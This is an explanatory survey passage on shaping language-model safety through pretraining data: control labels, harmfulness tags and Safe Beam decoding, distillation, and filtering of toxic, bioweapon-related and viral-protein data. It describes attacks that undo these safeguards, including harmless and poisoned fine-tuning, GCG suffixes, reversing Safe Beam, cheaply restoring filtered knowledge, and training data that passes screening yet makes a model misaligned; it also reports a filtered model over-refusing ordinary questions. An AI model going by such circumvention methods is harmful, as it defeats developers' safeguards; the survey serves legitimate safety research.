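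As with an unlabelled model, a harmful prompt raises the odds of a harmful continuation, and it can outweigh the label. If the classifier's mistakes do not depend on how the document begins, the odds of a harmful continuation after a prompt $s$ are

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{p(s\mid\text{harmful})}{p(s\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{0.10}{0.99}$$

The last factor is the effect of the "good" label. For the "bad" label, this factor is $0.90/0.01 = 90$. The table shows the resulting chance of a harmful continuation.

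| How much likelier the prompt is in harmful text | No label | "Good" label | "Bad" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2% | 0.2% | 65% |
| 10 times | 17% | 2% | 95% |
| 100 times | 67% | 17% | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 95% | 67% | over 99.9% |

If a label cuts the weight of the harmful component tenfold, a prompt that is ten times more likely in harmful documents than in others cancels the effect. Under the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, at $\beta=5$, a tenfold cut lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by less than half a sentence.

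The calculation is less reliable for blatant prompts. A competent classifier would almost never label a document "good" if it opens with a string of slurs, so the training data rarely contains that label followed by slurs. The model's response to such a prompt therefore depends on how the network generalises. Korbak and colleagues labelled every sentence separately, so a new "good" token could follow the hostile prompt, which is not possible when the label appears only at the top of a document.

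Anyone who controls the whole input can choose the "bad" label. A company that runs the model on its own servers can insert the "good" label and strip label tokens from users' messages, but it cannot do this once it has published the weights. Labelling also leaves hazardous knowledge in the model, since the model still trains on every weapon recipe in the corpus.

### From source codes to toxicity labels

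The technique began as a way to control style. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL*, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text in which each sequence began with a control code for its source. The model continued the prompt "A knife" with a scream and a weeping spider when given the code for horror stories, and with a four-star rating when given the code for product reviews. Source codes are a crude substitute for harm labels. When Gehman and colleagues tested CTRL, switching from its web code to its Wikipedia code barely reduced toxic continuations after toxic prompts.

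Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse, using Bayes' rule to work out which code best explains a given text:

$$q(c\mid x)\propto q(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

For example, the model associated a complaint about a landlord's lawsuit with a legal advice forum. Because of such associations, a prompt can also counteract a label's effect on the output. In one test, Keskar and colleagues combined the label for a politics forum with a French prompt, a pairing they did not find in the training data. The model continued in French about American immigration policy, so both the label and the prompt influenced the result.

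Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to toxicity in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. About 4% scored 0.5 or more and 35% scored below 0.1. Their first method, MEDA, puts "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1" in front of samples from these two groups. Their second, INST, uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both methods leave some samples in each group, and all samples that scored in between, unlabelled so that the model also learns to work without labels.

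They tested INST on a model with 8.3 billion parameters, using the prompts from Gehman and colleagues. For comparison, they trained a filtered model on a corpus in which non-toxic samples replaced the toxic ones. The last column shows how well each model detects offensive text, where a score of 50 is chance.

| Training and prompt | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Average on five benchmarks | Detecting offensive text |
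|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 64.9 | 54.7 |
| Filtered | 28% | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| INST, no label in the prompt | 30% | 65.3 | 61.7 |
| INST, "non-toxic" label in the prompt | 11% | not tested | not tested |

Most of the reduction came from using the label. If every prompt were equally risky, 1.7% of the ordinary model's continuations would be toxic, compared with 0.5% for INST with its label. Perspective API supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from toxic text that this classifier fails to flag. The filtered model detected offensive text almost as well as INST, although Prabhumoye and colleagues had expected filtering to weaken this ability.

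Real models seem to use labels less fully than the ideal model would. INST labels 90% of toxic samples, so only about 0.6% of the unlabelled samples are toxic, compared with 4% of the whole corpus. The ideal model would treat a missing label as evidence that a text is harmless, but leaving the label out lowered toxicity only slightly. However, each label covers a long sample, and many unlabelled samples may contain a toxic sentence or two, which could also explain the small reduction.

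The format and number of labels both affect how much toxicity falls. In a 357-million-parameter model, MEDA without a label in the prompt cut the probability of toxic output by 13%. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that exact scores to two decimal places reduced toxicity less than two fixed values did. In a longer run of INST with the label in the prompt, the reduction grew from 27% to 60% as the share of low-scoring samples with a label rose from 11% to 90%.

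Google soon used the technique in a commercial model. *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (Anil, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes control over toxicity at inference time "without additional overhead or impact on other capabilities". Google did this by attaching control tokens to a small fraction of the pretraining data, as the technology news site Synced (2023) reported.

### Rewriting, refusals and tags

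The most developed version combines labels with several kinds of new training text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, released as SafeLM. They first scored web pages for safety from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The scale is strict enough that a page can score 1 for containing "damn" and 2 for briefly mentioning religion or politics. Hate speech and instructions for crimes score 5.

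Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages, which they used to train and test cheaper classifiers. Their final score for each page is the higher of a language model's score and a small text classifier's score. On held-out pages, this combination caught 95% of those that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, and 75% of those it had scored 3 or more. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, caught 10% and 26%, respectively. By the earlier calculation, a label based on the higher threshold could achieve at most a fourfold reduction, because it would miss a quarter of the more harmful pages. Some of the language models they tried also flagged clearly harmless pages. One gave an article about a student's robotic sunglasses a score of 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure because the article joked about a "massive glowing ball" in the sky.

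Maini and colleagues then used the unsafe pages in four ways:

- For pages with scores of 1 to 3, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the text as a lesson, podcast or conversation that explains why the subject is sensitive. An image-gallery page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. This produced about 100 billion tokens.
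- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- The same model turned those dialogues into articles about the ethical principle involved, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.
- In unsafe text, they inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions amounting to 5% of the sequence length. The tag never appears in safe text.

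They added these measures one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. After pretraining, each model received the same instruction and safety training, except that the training for models pretrained with tags included some tagged examples. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because such harmless fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests the model complied with after this fine-tuning.

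| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Pages with a score of 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not given |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Harmfulness tags added | about 8% | not given |

Removing every unsafe page made the model slightly less safe by this measure. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The tags brought the largest single reduction, about 12 percentage points, although the paper attributes the largest gain to moral education, which contributed 5. Most of the 30-point improvement therefore came from adding text. These figures depend on the order of the steps, and Maini and colleagues did not report a model trained on unmodified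 data with tags alone, so how much labels would achieve by themselves is unknown. The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the correct response in the test.

The benefit appeared before any post-training. When Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as unfinished passages, the ordinary base model completed 44% of them harmfully, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Once safety-trained, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests, and the differences reappeared only after fine-tuning on mathematics. A model that had seen the tags only during instruction training then complied with about 30%, nearly four times the rate with tags in pretraining. Probably only the model with tags in pretraining was also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, so the comparison may not isolate the timing of the tags.

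The benchmark averages barely moved, but several of these tests could not have detected a loss. CommonsenseQA has five answers per question, so guessing scores 20%, and the four models for which Maini and colleagues report results scored between 19% and 21%. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, they scored between 27% and 29%. The GSM8K score fell from 7.0% with unmodified data to 4.7% with refusals and moral education, and the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.2% to 33.3%.

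The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but in its results section the safety-pretrained model was more helpful than the ordinary one on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

### Using the tag as a harm detector

The harmfulness tag works differently from a "good" label at the start of a document. The model learns to predict when a tag is likely, so its own probabilities become a harm classifier. In unsafe text, about one position in twenty holds a tag. An ideal model's probability that the next token is a tag is therefore about

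$$0.05\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{text so far})$$

Safe Beam search uses this probability while the model writes. It keeps several partial answers at once, ten in the later experiments, and repeats these steps:

1. Extend each partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extension, compute the probability that a tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
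4. From the rest, keep the most probable extensions.

Safe Beam compares candidates only with each other, so it always keeps half and discards half, even if all of them are harmless or all are harmful. It works only if some candidates lead away from harm, and the refusal data presumably helps to provide these. Someone with the weights could also reverse the rule and keep the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.

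Tags might also help without Safe Beam. A 100-token passage of tagged text has only about a 0.6% chance of containing no tag, so a long prompt without tags is strong evidence of safe text. More precisely, if the classifier catches a share $r$ of unsafe documents, $n$ tokens without a tag multiply the odds of unsafe text by

$$(1-r)+r\times0.95^{\,n}$$

As the prompt grows, this factor approaches $1-r$, almost the same as the effect of a "good" label. An ideal model would treat every untagged prompt as if it had that label. The INST result without labels gives some reason to doubt that real models do this well, although tags every twenty tokens are much harder to miss than one sentence at the top. The 8% figure could reflect this effect, Safe Beam or both.

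### When to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), from the same group, next varied when the interventions began. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, they pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model used the full set of interventions from the start. Two began on safe pages only and switched to the full set after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth trained on safe pages throughout. They then repeated the experiment without the tags.

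The best time to switch depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, the safest base and instruction-tuned models had switched at 20% or 60%, and the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. With Safe Beam, switching at 0% worked best at every stage. After fine-tuning on mathematics, switching at about 20% worked best with ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a good grasp of language, while Safe Beam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which longer exposure strengthens. Their measurements of the models' internal activations support the second explanation, since a simple linear classifier separated safe from unsafe text best in models trained with tags from the start. Korbak and colleagues, whose models also used labels during generation, had likewise found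 that labels worked best when present from the beginning.

Sam and colleagues got a different result with automated attacks using GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. With Safe Beam, models that switched at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than those that started at 0% or never switched. With ordinary sampling, the timing made no noticeable difference.

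The experiment varies the amount of safety data along with its timing, as the table shows.

| Start of interventions | Tokens of training with them | Average on seven benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that more safety data did not consistently give a safer model, which is a reasonable argument that timing has an effect. However, their error bars for safety appear to cover only repeated sampling from one model per condition, so differences between pretraining runs could also explain why starting in the middle worked best. Repeating the experiment with several runs per condition and a fixed amount of safety data would settle whether timing matters.

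The model with interventions from the start had the highest benchmark average, while the one that switched at 60% scored slightly below the one that never switched. Most of the first model's lead over the one that never switched comes from TriviaQA, which may mean that rewritten pages preserve facts that safe-only training loses. But Maini and colleagues' safe-only model scored 34.6% on TriviaQA, and the two studies must have run the test quite differently, so it is hard to say how much knowledge the models lost.

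Starting early also had little effect on how helpful models were on harmless requests. Under ordinary sampling, models with interventions starting at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often. Under Safe Beam, they refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their remaining answers were helpful.

### Passing the safety on to a stronger model

SafeLM kept its advantage in another group's tests. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and architecture, after both had received the same safety training. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised SafeLM's average attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.8%, and SmolLM2's from 2.6% to 14.2%. Both models always chose the most likely next token instead of using Safe Beam, so SafeLM was robust even without a search that avoids the tag.

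SafeLM was much less capable, however, averaging 27% on four benchmarks compared with 48% for SmolLM2. Shang and colleagues present this as a possible downside of safety pretraining, but SmolLM2 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens (*SmolLM2*, 2025), some 18 times the 600 billion used in the SafeLM experiments. Maini and colleagues also trained an ordinary model in the same setting as SafeLM. It scored 27.4% on MMLU, close to SafeLM's 26.6% and far below SmolLM2's 49.6%, so most of the gap is probably due to the amount of training. It is still unknown whether safety pretraining would reduce capability at 11 trillion tokens.

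Shang and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both models through distillation. SmolLM2 responded to prompts from Maini and colleagues' safety data, and was trained to bring its next-token probabilities on those responses closer to SafeLM's by minimising reverse KL. A second loss, ordinary maximum likelihood on instruction data, preserved SmolLM2's other abilities. The table includes a variation in which SmolLM2 learned from SafeLM's responses instead of its own, and another in which the teacher's safety came only from post-training.

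| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 distilled from SafeLM on its own responses | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2 distilled from SafeLM on SafeLM's responses | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2 distilled from the post-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

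Only distillation from SafeLM on the student's own responses made the student more robust. Shang and colleagues argue that this method works because SafeLM can correct mistakes the student actually makes. The version trained on SafeLM's responses also used forward KL, so the direction of the divergence may account for part of the difference. All five models looked safe before fine-tuning, so a developer who tested them only then would have had no warning of the threefold gap between the distilled students.

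The effect also appeared in larger models from another family, though it was weaker. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters tokenize text differently from SafeLM, so Shang and colleagues had to match stretches of text before comparing probabilities. After fine-tuning on mathematics, distillation lowered the attack success rate from 18.7% to 11.6% for the smaller model and from 16.7% to 11.9% for the larger. The gain was bigger for a model that handles both images and text. Fine-tuning it on science questions raised its attack success rate from zero to 33% with ordinary safety training, but only to 9% with distillation from SafeLM.

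Protection against deliberate tampering was much weaker. When Shang and colleagues replaced 10% of the mathematics problems with harmful questions and answers, the distilled SmolLM2 complied with 51% of harmful requests on a separate test, compared with 57% for the ordinary safety-trained model. When they replaced 20% or more, the two models were about equally unsafe. SafeLM itself complied with 23% of requests when harmful examples made up 20% of the data, and 41% when they made up 40%.

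## Filtering and down-weighting harmful text

A model trained on labelled text still learns to predict the harmful text. Developers who don't want this can give harmful text less weight in the loss or remove it. Both methods keep maximum likelihood as the objective, and both work much better against some kinds of harm than others.

### The same objective with a new target

Suppose a developer multiplies the log loss on each document by a fixed weight $w(x)\ge 0$. Let $Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[w(x)]$ be the average weight, and define a new distribution

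$$p_w(x)=\frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{Z}$$

A weighted average over $p$ equals $Z$ times an ordinary average over $p_w$, so

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[w(x)\log q(x)\big]=-Z\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_w}\big[\log q(x)\big]=Z\,\big[KL(p_w\,\|\,q)+H(p_w)\big]$$

Minimising the weighted loss minimises the forward KL to $p_w(x) = w(x)p(x)/Z$, where $Z$ makes the distribution sum to one, because neither $Z$ nor the entropy $H(p_w)$ depends on the model. The objective is still maximum likelihood, but the target distribution is $p_w$ instead of $p$. Filtering sets $w$ to 0 for flagged documents and 1 for the rest.

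The derivation holds only if the weights stay fixed during training. Loss truncation and TaiLr compute their weights from the model's own probabilities, so their target shifts as the model learns. With fixed weights of the form $w(x)=e^{r(x)/\tau}$, the target equals the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, provided the starting model matches the data exactly. In that ideal case, a developer could weight the documents before pretraining or apply the reward afterwards and get the same model either way.

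In the corpus where 3% of documents are harmful, giving each harmful document the weight $w$ multiplies the odds of harm by $w$. The last column of the table gives the added loss for a model that predicts harmful documents only as well as one trained on clean text. It is based on the earlier estimate of 365 nats per 500-token harmful document.

| Weight on harmful documents | Harmful share of the target | Added loss, nats per document |
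|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.31% | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving harmful text a small weight makes harmful output rare, but an ideal model would still be just as competent at writing it, as it would be after a uniformly low reward in post-training. A real network would learn down-weighted text more slowly, and might never learn facts that occur only a few times. Only a weight of zero removes all reward for predicting harmful text. The target then contains no continuation for a plainly harmful prompt, so the model's response depends on how it generalises from the remaining text.

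No filter catches everything, and the documents it misses matter more for a tendency, such as insulting people, than for rare knowledge. Suppose 20 million documents in a corpus contain insults, 20 explain a dangerous procedure, and a filter catches 95% of each. A million insulting documents remain, which is plenty to learn from, and the words in them also occur in harmless text. About one document on the procedure remains, and a model may learn little from it. If 2,000 documents had explained the procedure, 100 would remain, and the filter might fail. Insults are also easier to restore after filtering, because someone need only encourage the model to combine words it already knows, whereas restoring the procedure requires supplying the information.

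### What toxicity filters remove

Early studies used filtering to reduce a model's tendency to produce toxic text. Welbl and colleagues trained copies of their model on C4 documents that scored below one of three toxicity thresholds. They also tried filtering the output instead of the training data, sampling up to four continuations until a separate classifier approved one. The table shows the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

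| Training documents kept | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 87% | 44% |
| 85% | 9% | 63% | 28% |
| 57% | 11% | 56% | 20% |
| 22% | 4% | 41% | 17% |
| 100%, with output filter | 1% | 31% | 5% |

Discarding 78% of the corpus roughly halved the toxicity of text generated from toxic prompts, but the output filter did better on every reported measure. However, an output filter, like a "good" label, offers no protection once the weights are public.

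The strictest filter removed mostly harmless text by the classifier's own scores, since only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more. The losses were uneven because toxicity classifiers give higher scores to text that mentions identities such as "gay", and to African-American English. If a classifier flags 5% of harmless text in general but 30% of the harmless text in one dialect, filtering cuts that dialect's share of the corpus by about a quarter. Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity disproportionately worsened their models' predictions of text about and by marginalised groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxified models also wrote worse continuations of prompts in African-American English, which puts pressure on its speakers to change how they write.

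A filtered model may also become worse at recognising toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected data, then fine-tuned each one for the tasks they tested. Models trained with stricter toxicity filters generated less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxicity. On question answering, a filter that kept 61% of C4 lowered average scores by 2.7%. An inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic 8% of documents, raised them by 1.7% and gave the best toxicity detection on every dataset.

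Some of the losses could come from training on less data, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the roughly 4% of samples they removed, and their filtered model was better at detecting offensive text than the unfiltered one. But a shortage of data cannot explain why the inverse filter helped. Toxic documents in these corpora tend to be long and well written, partly because so many are books. This overlap probably also explains why filtering out low-quality text made Longpre and colleagues' models *more* toxic, since a filter for one property also changes the share of text with correlated properties.

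Thresholds do not transfer well either. Longpre and colleagues used the same classifier as Welbl and colleagues, but removing documents that scored above 0.5 eliminated 24% of C4. Their version of C4 lacked the usual keyword filter, but that seems unlikely to explain the fortyfold difference between the two results.

### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

Filtering looks more promising for keeping knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with more science and instructions. They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology relevant to weapons, and measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover related but fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for the dangerous kind.

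They built the filter in two stages:

1. A list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from relevant papers. A document containing at least two of them goes to the next stage.
2. A small classifier, which reads those documents and decides which to remove.

The strong version skips the classifier and removes every document that the list flags. This removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents, whereas a lenient setting of the classifier would have removed only 0.9% of pretraining documents. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to training compute.

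Models can often guess a multiple-choice answer without seeing the question. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a separate selection of questions, they scored each answer by the probability the model gave it when it wasn't shown the other options. Chance is 25% on both tests. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

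| Filter in pretraining, then in midtraining | Options shown | Options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only, then terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only, then both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages, then both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored at about chance level when the answer options were hidden, but kept half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when the options were shown. The remaining lead could come from residual knowledge, or from skill at multiple-choice tests that still helps after guessable questions are removed. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

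The main claim is that filtering makes a model harder to tamper with. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, on 24,453 papers about the filtered topics, including papers that the test questions were based on. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

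Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, because filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read. Circuit breaking did impair answers in this test, so the two methods complement each other. No combination resisted an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts. This is a serious gap for models that can search the web, although someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model.

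O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing knowledge with falsehoods by adding papers that another model had rewritten with incorrect biology. This did not convincingly improve on filtering and often raised scores on the test. They suspect that even false biology made the model more familiar with the subject, and so better at guessing.

These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, whose model trained only on safe pages complied with slightly more harmful requests than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of those models and confirmed that filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning. They hypothesize that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity and willingness to help with a harmful request need no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. This hypothesis rests on comparing different studies,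 but it fits the arithmetic of imperfect filters.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect a few days after *Deep Ignorance* appeared. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replaced it with text from a larger pool. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology, and the results for mathematics were noisy. The unfiltered model knew little, so the experiment could not show how much knowledge filtering would remove from a strong model. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

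### Masking single tokens

A document filter has to discard a whole article because of one dangerous paragraph, or keep the paragraph for the sake of the article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They compared two methods:

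- Loss masking, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, only skips the loss on medical tokens.
- Removal also replaces each medical token with a special placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Loss masking applies the weighting from the start of this section to each token. An ideal model would give each possible next token a probability proportional to its probability in the data times the chance that it isn't masked. It would therefore avoid medical words wherever another continuation exists.

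Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens harmed performance on biology less than filtering documents did. They measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse on most other subjects.

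An attacker may not need 7,000 times as much compute to undo a 7,000-fold slowdown. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking.

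Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject is harder to control, as the toxicity results might suggest. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model generalised badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones is easy, while recognising toxicity requires noticing when familiar words have a bad sense in context. This is supported by their finding that filtered models could separate medicine from other subjects but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model could therefore learn to refuse all questions on a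 removed subject, but it probably couldn't learn to refuse only the dangerous ones.

Gradient routing goes further by confining the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network during training. A developer can then remove that part before release and keep a complete version for trusted users.

### Protein models and the cost of undoing a filter

Protein language models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Their developers often publish the weights and rely on filtering the training data to limit misuse. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study involving the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins.

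Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. In a test comparing predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest model without filtering, but by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Broader filters also had a larger effect. At 650 million parameters, widening the filter from 0.11% to 4.8% of the database increased the damage to viral predictions from 0.102 to 0.161 nats, and this increase was greater in larger models.

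The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, and they were the only family for which the damage to mutation predictions was statistically clear. Predictions for the influenza family barely changed. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so filtering could do the most damage there. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model once, so the exact trend with model size is uncertain.

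The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld sequences. Models of every size recovered nearly all of their lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the pretraining budget. The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ operations each), or $47 to $79 of computing time. The cost rose with model size. Larger models learned faster per step but had more lost performance to recover.

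### Why the two studies disagree about durability

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering resistant to tampering. Casper went further in a University of Oxford (2025) press release, saying that the language model trained on filtered data had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues, however, say filtering is not durable.

Much of the disagreement is about the standard of comparison. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly

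$$6\times 6.9\times10^{9}\times 3.05\times10^{8}\approx 13\ \text{exaFLOPs}$$

This is close to what it took to restore the largest protein model. It is far more than the few hundred steps that defeat other safeguards, but still very little in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack on the language model costs about $50, and say that less than $100 would reverse the safeguard. They assume that 10,000 steps are enough for recovery, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the models were still resisting at that point. Full recovery could therefore cost more, though even ten times as much would be only $500. O'Brien and colleagues also note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands.

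The outcomes also differed, probably because of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on the withheld sequences and tested the models on others from the same families. O'Brien and colleagues had removed over 8% of all documents. If those were of average length, they held about 42 billion tokens, and the attack put back less than 1% of that amount. An attacker can download most of the missing protein sequences from public databases, but restoring a language model's knowledge of weapons requires finding and selecting suitable text, which may take the expertise the attacker hoped to get from the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, though nobody knows how much data a real attacker would need.

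Filtering therefore protects best when the missing information is scarce. If the information is public, someone can undo the protection for less than $100 at the sizes tested so far. Scale, an AI training data company, and several universities reached a similar conclusion about biological models. They found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers after filtering and that common techniques can recover it.

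It is unclear how durability will change in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took a larger share of the pretraining budget as models grew, while Rathi and Radford found that it took a smaller share. The difference may be because Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few in its prompt.

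### When the labels are wrong or incomplete

A classifier's good test score does not guarantee a good filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. A large prompted model did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed documents and false alarms) of 0.96. A fine-tuned classifier small enough to run on the whole corpus scored 0.94. But when they added the prompted model as a second check, the resulting filter slightly *raised* the trained model's score on dangerous knowledge. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

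Rathi and Radford also flipped some of their labels at random, and even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the filtering threshold, which removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. Larger models were less affected by this, since they could learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text, but every model lost some general ability.

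Perfect labels would still leave a harder problem, because a model can acquire a behaviour from text that does not show it. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discussed this in June 2026, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model imitates sample answers. An earlier post by the same team, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, had traced most safety-relevant properties of Google DeepMind's Gemini models to pretraining and this stage together, and not to reinforcement learning. Deleting the examples that display an unwanted property ought then to remove it, yet the behaviour survived. The post offers seven hypotheses, and a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, *Google DeepMind Explores Why SFT Filters Fail for LLM Safety*, names four of them:

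- The model may simply generalise from the examples that remain.
- It may pick up the trait through subliminal learning, as the students of bear-loving teachers did.
- The remaining answers may lead it to adopt a persona that has the unwanted property.
- The cause may lie in the distribution of prompts.

Deleting every document that displays a trait still leaves the trait's correlates in the weighted target $p_w$. A model that learned the link between the trait and its correlates elsewhere can infer the trait from what is left. This is much less of a problem when filtering out a laboratory procedure, because a model can hardly infer the procedure from the style of unrelated answers.

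Someone can also write text to exploit this weakness. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

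## What happens when harmful or exemplary text is added

Developers who filter harmful text out of a corpus assume that doing so will make the model safer. Two groups of researchers tested that assumption by adding text while keeping maximum likelihood as the objective. One group added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, and the other added documents about AI systems that behave well or badly.

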